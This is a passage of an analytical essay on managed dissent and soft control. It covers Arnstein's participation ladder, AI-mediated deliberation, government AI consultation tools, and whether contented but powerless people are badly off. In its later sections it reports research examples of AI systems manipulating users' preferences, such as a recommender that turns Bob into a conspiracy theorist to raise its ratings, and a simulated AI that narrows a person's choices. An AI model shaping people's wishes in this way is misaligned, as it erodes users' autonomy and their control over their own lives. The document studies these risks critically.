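When American cities planned anti-poverty programmes in the 1960s, federal rules required them to involve poor residents. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) ranked eight ways of involving residents by how much power they got over the result. She had worked on citizen participation at the federal housing department, and thought most cities offered little more than a ritual.

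| Rung | What officials do | Arnstein's category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put residents on committees that approve existing plans | Nonparticipation |
| 2. Therapy | Treat residents' attitudes as the problem | Nonparticipation |
| 3. Informing | Announce plans, with no way to reply | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Ask for opinions, with no promise to use them | Tokenism |
| 5. Placation | Let residents advise, or give a few of them seats, but keep the decision | Tokenism |
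| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Give residents most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Let residents run the programme | Citizen power |

Her example of therapy comes from Pennsylvania, where a hospital doctor told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and give it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, and its board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

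In the town with the incinerator, the complaints forum is consultation, and a paid seat for the loudest critic would be placation.

The ladder ranks power, but people without power sometimes have influence. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents were only being consulted, but they explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners probably had no strong reason to prefer consumer education, though, so it was easy for them to change their minds.

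Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder is also little help when officials claim that a programme is on a higher rung than it is.

### Four questions to ask of any channel

Four questions make such claims easier to check:

1. Can the channel produce an outcome the controller opposes?
2. Who sets its agenda?
3. Can participants organise outside it?
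4. Can outsiders check how it handled people's contributions?

A controller that always wins may simply be popular, so its victories prove little. It is more useful to compare what happens when participants object with what happens when they don't:

influence = share of proposals dropped after an objection − share dropped without one.

Suppose that over five years the forum objects to 20 of the council's proposals and accepts 40. If the council drops 1 of the 20 and 2 of the 40, it has dropped 5 percent of each group, and the forum seems to have no influence. If it drops 8 of the 20 and still 2 of the 40, the rates are 40 percent and 5 percent, a difference of 35 percentage points. That difference can overstate the forum's influence, because the council may have dropped those eight proposals because they cost too much. It can also understate the forum's influence, because the council may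 fear the forum so much that it never proposes anything unpopular for the forum to defeat.

The outcomes also have to matter to the controller. China's government can settle local wage disputes without risking its hold on power, so even thousands of settlements would not show that workers can change national policy. Free elections clearly meet this test because a government can lose office in them, as India's did in 1977. The influence of a permitted opposition can also change over time. Brazil's could not take power in 1970 but could by 1985.

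Whoever controls the agenda can make a channel for dissent harmless, even if its votes count. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where members of a parents' group demanded to know why residents had not helped to write the city's grant application. Officials responded by asking the 300 people present for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic.

People who can speak only inside a channel have little to bargain with if the people running it ignore them, so it matters whether they can also organise outside it. Participants usually see only their own contributions, so someone else has to be able to check what happened to the rest. AI makes that harder if no person has read all the contributions.

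### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-tested AI system for group discussion and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Groups of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. Members then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised versions for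 another vote.

In 75 groups, one person was trained and promised a bonus to write a statement that would compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The process also brought people closer together. The researchers scored agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. The minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. Its views got 29 percent of the weight in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one, so the statements did not simply leave them out. Even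 so, participants' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But they had not tried to slant them, so the trial can't show what a controller who did could achieve.

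The machine has a mixed record on the four questions. No public decision depended on the results. The researchers set the agenda and screened out questions that might provoke offensive comments. Participants never spoke to one another, which may have made them more candid but gave them no chance to find allies. However, they could easily check the statement against what they had written and ask for changes.

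That check gets much weaker in large groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by members of the same team, says it is already hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions includes opinions that nobody expressed, and warns that large groups might get short, bland statements. The paper proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, and finally across all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level to see where their objection disappeared. The paper says this method still needs testing in practice.

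Others doubt that agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had argued that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. But officials could still manage dissent by quoting the agreed part and ignoring the rest.

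*Habermolt* (2026) suggests AI representatives that deliberate for people who have no time to read and write. Those people would find it harder to notice if their representative conceded too easily. Some may not take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

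### When AI reads the public's answers

Governments already use AI for the more routine job of sorting what people send them. The British government's tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. It cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

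Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that the AI tool Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had one. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives a fairer comparison. On a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82, and human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. Consult seems to sort responses about as well as people do, at least by the government's own evaluation.

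Canada's experience was less reassuring. In October 2025 its government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new AI strategy and received about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Only three of the questions concerned safety and public trust, as CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) notes, although 85 percent of people polled that August wanted governments to regulate AI. Officials used four language models to find common themes in the answers. They claimed a success rate of at least 90 percent but did not explain how they measured success, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Their report also omitted how many people held each view.

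The government published the papers it had commissioned from experts, but not the public's answers. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the expert papers with the official summary and found that the summary had softened blunt warnings about Canada's slow progress into balanced language that hid disagreements. His comparison is not precise, because he also used AI summaries. Nobody outside the government could do even this rough check on how the public's answers were summarised.

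On the four questions, the government controlled the agenda and did not release the public's answers. The themes it reported were close to what ministers had already been saying. But its critics could organise freely. More than 160 people and organisations signed an open letter rejecting the process, and some of them launched their own "people's consultation". Canadians can also vote the government out. This looks more like a poor consultation in a working democracy than a system of managed dissent.

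A tool can lose important objections without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 residents write to the council about the incinerator:

- 600 complain about lorries and smells.
- 250 welcome the cheap heat.
- 138 worry about house prices.
- 12 point out that the permit relies on wind readings from a hilltop, while the school lies in a valley where smoke would collect on winter mornings.

The tool files the 12 submissions under "general health worries". The council's report covers only themes that appear in at least 5 percent of submissions, or 50, so it omits the only objection that might have overturned the permit. The council reroutes the lorries and announces that it has listened. The tool has still classified 98.8 percent of the submissions correctly, well above Canada's target.

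Real models have a mild tendency of this kind. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, and in one part of the study gave them 1,000 opinions at a time to summarise. Another AI model then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower than others on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on one about AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the gap is probably real. But it is small, and the AI's scores agreed only moderately with those of human judges. The study also can't show whether the missing points were important, which is all that matters in the town.

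### Participation-washing

Companies also consult the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' behaviour, and changed parts of its published rules in response. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and later added one of them, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

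Participants in Anthropic's exercise could write the statements that others voted on, so they had some control over the agenda. But both companies decided which results to adopt, and neither let the public decide whether to build the next model.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participation to look responsible while keeping its power. They distinguish consulting people from giving them lasting influence over a system. They also point out that many people already help build AI without recognition, for example by labelling data.

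Governments are open to the same criticism. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found little sign that officials in Australia, the United States or Colombia had used what people told them in consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and more than half of the respondents in Colombia were academics. The governments had barely advertised the consultations. They could have been avoiding unwelcome opinions, but it could just as easily have been incompetence.

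Defenders of such exercises have reasonable replies. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, point out that developers have to decide when a chatbot should take sides, and that this has led some to ask the public. A company that asks and then makes a few changes has done more than one that never asks. A thousand paid volunteers have no mandate to bind hundreds of millions of users. AI could also make consultation more accountable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that American agencies could use it to group comments by objection and explain how they considered each one.

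These replies show that non-binding consultation can be useful, but they don't rule out that companies also use it to hold off regulation. Showing that companies do this would take evidence that a consultation had reduced demands for binding rules. The participants' lack of power is not enough, because consultation could reassure people or provoke them, as Truex's and Distelhorst's studies of China suggest.

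### When both protest and quiet count as proof

Like Marcuse's account of protest, claims of managed dissent can be impossible to disprove. If the town's residents are quiet, a believer can say that the council has pacified them. If they march, the believer can say that the march was a safety valve.

By the rules of probability, quiet and protest can't both be evidence of control. The estimate before looking must equal the average of the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each observation is:

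P(control) = P(control | quiet) × P(quiet) + P(control | protest) × P(protest).

Suppose the believer puts the chance of control at 30 percent and thinks a quiet year and a year with protest are equally likely. If a quiet year would raise the estimate to 40 percent, a year with protest has to lower it to 20 percent.

To avoid this, the believer has to say beforehand which observations would count against the claim. The claim would be weaker if the council dropped the incinerator after the forum objected, or if closing the forum made no difference to the number of protests. King and colleagues' study of Chinese censorship was a test of this kind, because it could have found that censors mainly deleted criticism. Researchers have also proposed measures of gradual disempowerment that could be used to test similar claims.

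Quiet has other possible causes, and each predicts something more than quiet:

| Why people might be quiet | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| They have what they want | They stay satisfied when they learn more |
| They are afraid | They complain more when answers are secret or punishment is unlikely |
| Each is waiting for others to act | Many are angry in private, and a small event can set off a large protest |
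| They are unsure what to think | Clear information makes them more active |
| Other problems seem more urgent | They act when the issue affects them directly |
| Soft control is working | Similar people without the comfort or the channel protest more |

Several can be true at once, as they may have been in East Germany.

People have been fairly quiet about AI itself, but contentment is a poor explanation for this. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, but most expected them to damage the labour market, and many wanted the government to intervene. They also showed considerable potential for political mobilisation, which the researchers measured partly through signatures on Change.org petitions.

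The researchers then presented competing political arguments about AI's economic effects. The arguments moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to raise the subject. If so, an issue can stay quiet even when many people are worried and nobody is managing their dissent. But signing an online petition is a small act, and the result may not apply to someone who has just lost a job to a machine.

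### Safeguards

Publishing submissions is the easiest protection. In the invented town, anyone could search 1,000 published submissions for the word "wind". The best evidence that publication helps is the difference between what Geist could check and what he couldn't. Publication can discourage people from speaking frankly, but officials can remove names, and 81 of the 241 individuals who answered the American consultation were anonymous anyway. Software can also help readers check a summary. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for an EU consultation that links every claim it extracts to the paragraph it came from.

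A large enough audit can find omissions even when privacy prevents the submissions from being published. An auditor who reads 50 of the 1,000 submissions at random has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12 about the wind. Reading 200 raises the chance to 93 percent. The auditor also has to recognise that the submission matters. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes checking whether a summary preserves the structure of the arguments, which might help.

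Auditors should also be independent of the tool's developers. The Alan Turing Institute reported that the British transport department's consultation tool was less accurate for some demographic groups, but Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* notes that the institute had helped to develop the tool. Official records may be too limited to replace an audit. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), staff from an ombudsman's office and civil-society groups examined a city's public register of algorithms and found its information about risk assessments inadequate for challenging a system in court.

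Making results binding is the most direct answer to the first of the four questions, but it also gives people a reason to attack the channel. In 2023 a British consultation on vaping received 118,756 responses, 90,835 of them from bots, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. Almost 80 percent of the genuine responses supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted the bots as well, support would have been only about 19 percent, and in a binding vote whoever ran the bots would have decided the outcome. Results should therefore be binding only where organisers can verify who is taking part, as in an election or a randomly selected assembly.

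Arnstein gives the main evidence that people can win binding power. New Haven residents won 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed their neighbourhood's plan, along with $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. But the city council kept a final veto, and Arnstein wrote too early to know whether the neighbourhood would be better off.

About 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it. This is a good reason to protect people's ability to organise outside official channels.

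A service can improve while its users lose the ability to challenge how it works. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared the histories of four technologies meant to act for their users. Spam filters made inboxes much better, but organised opposition to how companies decide what counts as spam collapsed. Ad blocking stayed more open to challenge, partly because volunteers maintained blocklists that anyone could copy and change. These are interpretations of four cases, and better filters may also have given people less reason to organise.

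Groups need money to organise, as well as permission. In Philadelphia, a federation of neighbourhood groups threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won a veto over plans before they reached the city council. It also got more than $20,000 a month to pay its own organisers and planners. But the money came through a city agency, so the federation risked losing it if it fought the city too hard.

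## Is a contented population without power badly off?

Suppose the invented town has closed its incinerator. Everyone is healthy, comfortable and pleased with life, and nobody fears the police. But residents can't vote out, sue or overrule the council that arranges this, and most of them no longer want to. Soft control usually looks bad because it stops people from fixing something that hurts them, such as smoke over a school. Nothing is hurting these residents, so if anything is still wrong, it must be the lack of power itself or the way the council produced their contentment.

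Whether a contented population without power is badly off is a separate question from whether it has been wronged. Someone can wrong you without making you worse off, for example by reading your diary and putting it back.

### If only happiness or satisfied wishes count

Hedonists about well-being think that how good your life is for you depends entirely on your pleasures and pains. The residents have plenty of pleasure and little pain, so a hedonist would say they are doing well. On this view, lacking a vote isn't bad for them if it never affects their experience.

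Desire theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want, so residents who don't want a vote lose nothing without one. But suppose they do want to govern themselves, and the council holds elections and secretly ignores the results. On the standard theory, they are worse off even if they never find out, because they aren't getting what they want. They are no worse off on a subjective version of the theory, in which it is enough to believe that you have what you want.

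A hedonist can still object to powerlessness because it is risky. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a cruel or incompetent group takes over the council. Someone who lives for 70 years then has about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.99^70) of living under such a group at some point. Voters also choose bad governments, but can vote them out. This is a good practical reason to want power, but it weakens as the council becomes more reliable, and the hedonist would have no objection if the council were perfectly reliable.

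### The experience machine

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick invented a thought experiment that many philosophers took to refute hedonism. In his 1989 version, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. You would not remember plugging in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so you don't need to stay behind to help them.

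Most people say they would refuse to plug into an "experience machine" that simulates a pleasant life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent refused in one test and 71 percent in another. If pleasure were all that mattered to them, they should have accepted. Nozick concluded that people also care about contact with reality and about actually doing things, not just feeling that they have done them.

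What most people prefer doesn't prove what is valuable. The more careful argument is that so many people care about reality because it matters, and that this best explains their answers. But De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues for other explanations, including risk aversion and status quo bias (an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are).

In an experiment published in 2010, De Brigard asked American students to imagine that they were already living in a machine and could leave. When he told them that their real lives would be worse, only 3 of 24 chose reality. In another version, he said only that real life was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 percent preferred to stay in the machine. People who valued reality very highly should have been more willing to leave.

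De Brigard's experiments used small groups, and in his scenarios leaving the machine also meant losing everyone you knew. Wanting to avoid that is hardly an irrational bias. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that Smith criticised the experiments for treating relationships differently from Nozick's story. Smith's own tests suggested that this difference could make status quo bias look larger than it was.

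Weijers tried to write a fairer version, in which participants advised a stranger called Boris. In an early trial, about 60 percent said Boris should connect when the story was designed to remove status quo bias, compared with 48 percent when it was not. The machine in that trial let Boris make his own decisions, but Weijers later changed the wording so that Boris would only feel as if he were making them. He concluded that the fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

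In Weijers's test, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine ignored some of the scenario's terms, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

The thought experiment therefore can't settle whether hedonism is true. It is also an imperfect guide to the contented town, where people have real friends and bring up real children. It fits best if the council runs sham elections, since residents then have the experience of governing themselves without doing it. If they know they have no say and don't mind, they are under no illusion. They still miss out on governing themselves, but they do most other things people value.

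### Contentment as evidence

The residents might say they are happy only because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes Elster's criticism, that such preferences are not autonomous, from the objection raised by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum argue that people's satisfaction is poor evidence of how well they are doing if they have adapted to deprivation.

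Sen, an Indian economist, cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after a famine. Among widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, whose health was probably worse. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the American philosopher Nussbaum (2001) describes malnourished women in southern India without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a problem. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this kind of adaptation to deprivation is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of well-being.

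A doctor could have found the harm that the women in both cases weren't complaining about, but would find nothing wrong with the residents of the contented town. Nussbaum could still say that the residents lack something, because her list of what everyone should be able to do includes taking part in politics. But the fact that contentment is an unreliable sign of wellbeing doesn't show that political power belongs on the list. That claim needs a separate argument, and a hedonist won't accept it just because malnourished people sometimes say they are fine.

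### A kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers such an argument in *Republicanism* (1997). He holds that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but he is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law of the time allows him to stop her whenever he wants.

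On this view, the residents are unfree even if the council never mistreats anyone. Pettit doesn't have to show that they are secretly unhappy or have false beliefs. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner can't become free just by no longer wanting to leave. Pettit adds that charming the guard into opening the door wouldn't free the prisoner either, because he would still depend on the guard's goodwill.

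Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They think a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere loses less freedom than Pettit claims. They also point out that a large enough group of neighbours could always unite to interfere in someone's life, so perhaps nobody can be completely free of domination. Pettit can answer that laws and courts make this much harder for neighbours, whereas nothing restrains the council.

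Domination also requires someone who dominates. Suppose nobody runs the contented town, and its people lost their influence because video feeds and performance bonuses gradually displaced local politics. They might have no more control over their lives than Nora does, but they would have no master. Pettit's argument therefore applies well to a state or a company, and perhaps to an AI system that can decide to interfere, but less clearly to a gradual loss of influence that nobody directs.

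Even where there is a master, Pettit's argument is about freedom and standing more than well-being. He could agree that the residents are doing well and still say that the council wrongs them. To remedy this, residents would need a secure power to challenge and remove the council, but they would not have to take part in politics regularly. A contented town that never used this power could still be free.

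### When is it wrong to shape what people want?

Every preference has causes. People who value voting usually learned to value it from parents and teachers, so we cannot condemn a council merely because it shaped its residents' wishes.

Elster's answer depends on how the preference formed. The fox changes its mind without noticing, because wanting something out of reach is frustrating. A monk who deliberately trains himself to want less is different, and so is someone who tries living in a city and finds she prefers the country. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, builds on this, arguing that the problem is covert influence, which the person affected can't be aware of.

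One way to tell an adaptive preference from a freely formed one is to offer the missing option. The fox should want the grapes again once it can reach them, while the woman who tried the city will still prefer the country. The Beijing students kept reading foreign news long after Chen and Yang stopped paying them, which suggests that their earlier lack of interest was partly adaptive. But this test works badly against a very effective controller. Huxley's conditioned children would refuse freedom if offered it, so they would appear to have chosen freely.

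Another possible test is whether people agreed to the process. A smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes has agreed to let someone steer her. But children can't consent to their upbringing in any society, so lack of consent doesn't distinguish the contented town from others.

A third approach asks whether people approve of what was done to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that nudging people is legitimate if they later judge themselves better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have caused the approval, and proposes that people should approve both before and after. But schooling fails Pettigrew's test when a child hates it at first and is later grateful for it. The test is also hard to apply to someone whom the council has raised to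 be content, because they have no earlier adult opinion to consult.

Carroll and colleagues show why this matters for AI. A person called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows them to him he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob rates the first one at −100 and each later one at +100, while showing him nothing scores 0. If the system shows him one at each of n steps, its total score is

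−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

This is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that tries to please Bob at every moment will convert him if it plans far enough ahead.

Serving only Bob's original wishes would prevent this, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one even after he had begun to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which wishes to serve. They find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong in some cases or forbids almost everything. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of Bob would prefer the outcome to the result of doing nothing, and in this example no action meets that condition.

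Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome. For instance, Bob might dislike his first few piano lessons and then come to love playing. The calculation can come out the same for education and corruption, so someone has to make a moral judgement about which changes are good. These examples are deliberately simple and prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help their friends without solving this problem.

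A practical compromise is to ask whether people would still approve if they understood how the council had shaped their wishes, and had time to think and real alternatives. This test can't give a certain answer, partly because somebody has to decide what qualifies as understanding. But it counts against a council whose methods would stop working if residents knew about them.

### AI that serves people's wishes

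Developers often aim to build AI that does what its users intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this isn't enough to make it safe, because simplifying what people want may be easier for a very capable system than satisfying complicated wishes. In the extreme outcome, which they call "domestication", people have their basic needs met but have given up most of their control over the world.

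People might not notice that they had lost power. Mitelut and colleagues discuss one theory that people feel in control when the brain's prediction of an action's result matches what happens. If so, people could still feel in control even if something else had influenced which action they chose. Much of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks such as pressing a button, so it falls far short of showing that a whole population could lose political power without noticing.

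Mitelut and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person repeatedly chose among four options that gave the same reward in the long run. The value of each option drifted at random, and the person kept using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most and slightly raised that option's value. Each increase was only 1/200 as large as the random changes, but the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

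The simulated person also received more reward than without the AI. A hedonist would call this an improvement, but Mitelut and colleagues describe this type of result as catastrophic for humanity's future. Their simulation assumed that recommendations change what the person values, so it shows that small influences can add up but doesn't show that real chatbots change what people value. A fixed limit on how far the AI could change an option's value largely preserved the person's choices.

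One proposal is that AI systems should evaluate people's future options separately from how well their current wishes are satisfied. The penalty for removing an option could be so large that no economic gain would make up for it. This would protect people's power even if they had stopped asking for it, but someone would have to decide which options matter, since some, such as a particular brand of toothpaste, don't need protection.

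Mitelut and colleagues also consider the objection that giving up some freedom for safety is natural, much as single cells gave up independence to form larger organisms. They reply by asking who would have the right to decide this for everyone, and whether handing nearly all control to AI could ever be safe. These are good questions about legitimacy and risk, but they don't show that a person who safely and willingly gave up control would be worse off.

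### Is it paternalistic to call contented people deceived?

A resident might tell the critics that she is happy, that she knows how the town works and that her wishes are none of their business. If they answer that the council has fooled her, they put their judgement above hers. They may also be wrong, since their own upbringing has shaped them too. Marcuse's wish to withdraw tolerance from some movements shows how far people can go once they believe others can't think for themselves.

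In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader takes this danger seriously but keeps the idea. She uses "adaptive preferences" for cases in which people perpetuate their own oppression or deprivation, or are content with it. She argues that critics who define such preferences as a lack of autonomy are especially likely to dismiss what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining the preferences by their effect on well-being instead, with room for different cultures' ideas of a good life. A critic can then tell a woman that she is malnourished without suggesting that she cannot make decisions.

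People who accept bad terms may also understand them well. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses secluded Muslim women in Old Delhi who disliked parts of their situation but valued others, and who knew what they would lose by rebelling. She sees them as bargaining within narrow limits rather than as dupes. The residents may likewise have decided that comfort matters more than a vote. But we learn less about what people want from a bargain if refusing it would mean losing their home or heating.

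Khader's approach is harder to apply to the contented town than to a village without clean water. The town's residents are healthy and comfortable, so a critic has to argue that political power is itself part of living well, and some residents will deny that.

Critics can avoid much of this dispute by asking only that residents have the power to remove the council. Nobody has to persuade residents that they are unhappy, and they can vote for the same council again. Elections do take time, set neighbours against each other and sometimes put worse people in charge. But the council's defenders can't very consistently reject the demand as paternalistic if the council has been deciding what residents should want.

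The residents might still abolish elections in a free and informed vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his later choices. A hedonist would not accept this as a principle, and living under a town council is not slavery. But residents who vote to keep the council for another five years can change their minds later, whereas abolishing elections would bind them and their children, who had no say.

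## Should this be counted as a catastrophic risk?

If the town's residents abolish elections and regret it ten years later, a lot depends on whether they can still restore them. Permanence also matters a great deal to researchers who study existential catastrophes, which they define as the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, whether or not people survive. A healthy, cheerful society could meet that definition if it had permanently closed off nearly every better future.

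### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes such a loss as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three ways this could happen. Humans could die out, or civilisation could either collapse and never recover or survive in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia.

He sorts dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, as EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains:

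- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. In an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone gives themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because the rules oblige everyone else to kill anyone who stops.
- Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- Most of its inhabitants want a desired dystopia. The EA Forum's example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an advanced society of machines that insist their lives are worth living but feel nothing at all.

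Soft control could produce any of the three kinds of dystopia. Engineered contentment would lead to a desired dystopia, if the result were bad enough to count as one. Managed dissent looks more like an enforced dystopia, because many people object but a minority keeps those objections from having any effect. If nobody is in control, the result could be an undesired dystopia. Each resident might prefer lively local politics to another evening of video clips, but one person switching off would not revive local politics.

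Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if entering it destroyed almost all of humanity's chances, even if it does not last for ever. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes the passage. If people come out of the dystopia with those chances intact, he calls it "a dark age in our story". By this test, two centuries of pacification followed by a recovery would not be an existential catastrophe, however much people lost during them.

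### A government that lasts a thousand years

Before most people were worried about AI, the economist Bryan Caplan considered in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether totalitarian governments had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In extracts he published on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state survives only if it manages the succession from one leader to the next. Rival states make that harder. To keep up with them, the regime has to let its future leaders see how people live elsewhere, and those leaders may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore thought the main dangers were world government and any technology that solved the problem of succession.

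In a passage that Econlib reprints, Caplan also put at 5 percent his "unconditional probability" that "a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next one thousand years" and then "last for a thousand years or more". The earlier 80,000 Hours profile restated this as a 5 percent risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", which is a much stronger claim. Caplan admitted that the number involved guesswork and wrote that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking him too seriously.

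In *Stable totalitarianism*, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours later used "a highly simplified calculation" to estimate the chance of stable totalitarianism at "below 1%" over "roughly the next century". The calculation includes a 5 percent chance that a dictator would achieve permanent rule if they tried and it were technically possible. 80,000 Hours says it is very unsure of all these figures.

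Neither estimate covers soft control. Both concern regimes that rely on terror, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is low partly because stable totalitarianism would be so awful that people would make a big effort to stop it. A comfortable population might make much less effort, which is a reason to worry more about soft control. But a ruler who depends on keeping people pleased has more ways to fail than one who rules by force. There seems to be no published estimate that accounts for both considerations.

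### Harm without an accident or a culprit

People often sort AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes incentives and institutions. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of AI making nuclear deterrence less stable, which could happen even if every system worked properly and nobody used one maliciously.

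A government that orders a chatbot to talk workers out of a strike is misusing it, but chatbots could also weaken unions without being misused. Suppose ten companies compete for users, and each makes its chatbot a little more sympathetic because users like that. People start taking their complaints about work to a chatbot instead of a union meeting, and unions lose members even though every product works as its maker intended. Fining one company would achieve little, because its customers could move to the other nine.

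"Structural" describes where a risk comes from, so a structural risk can be of any size. The loss of union members might be a minor problem or the beginning of a very serious one.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

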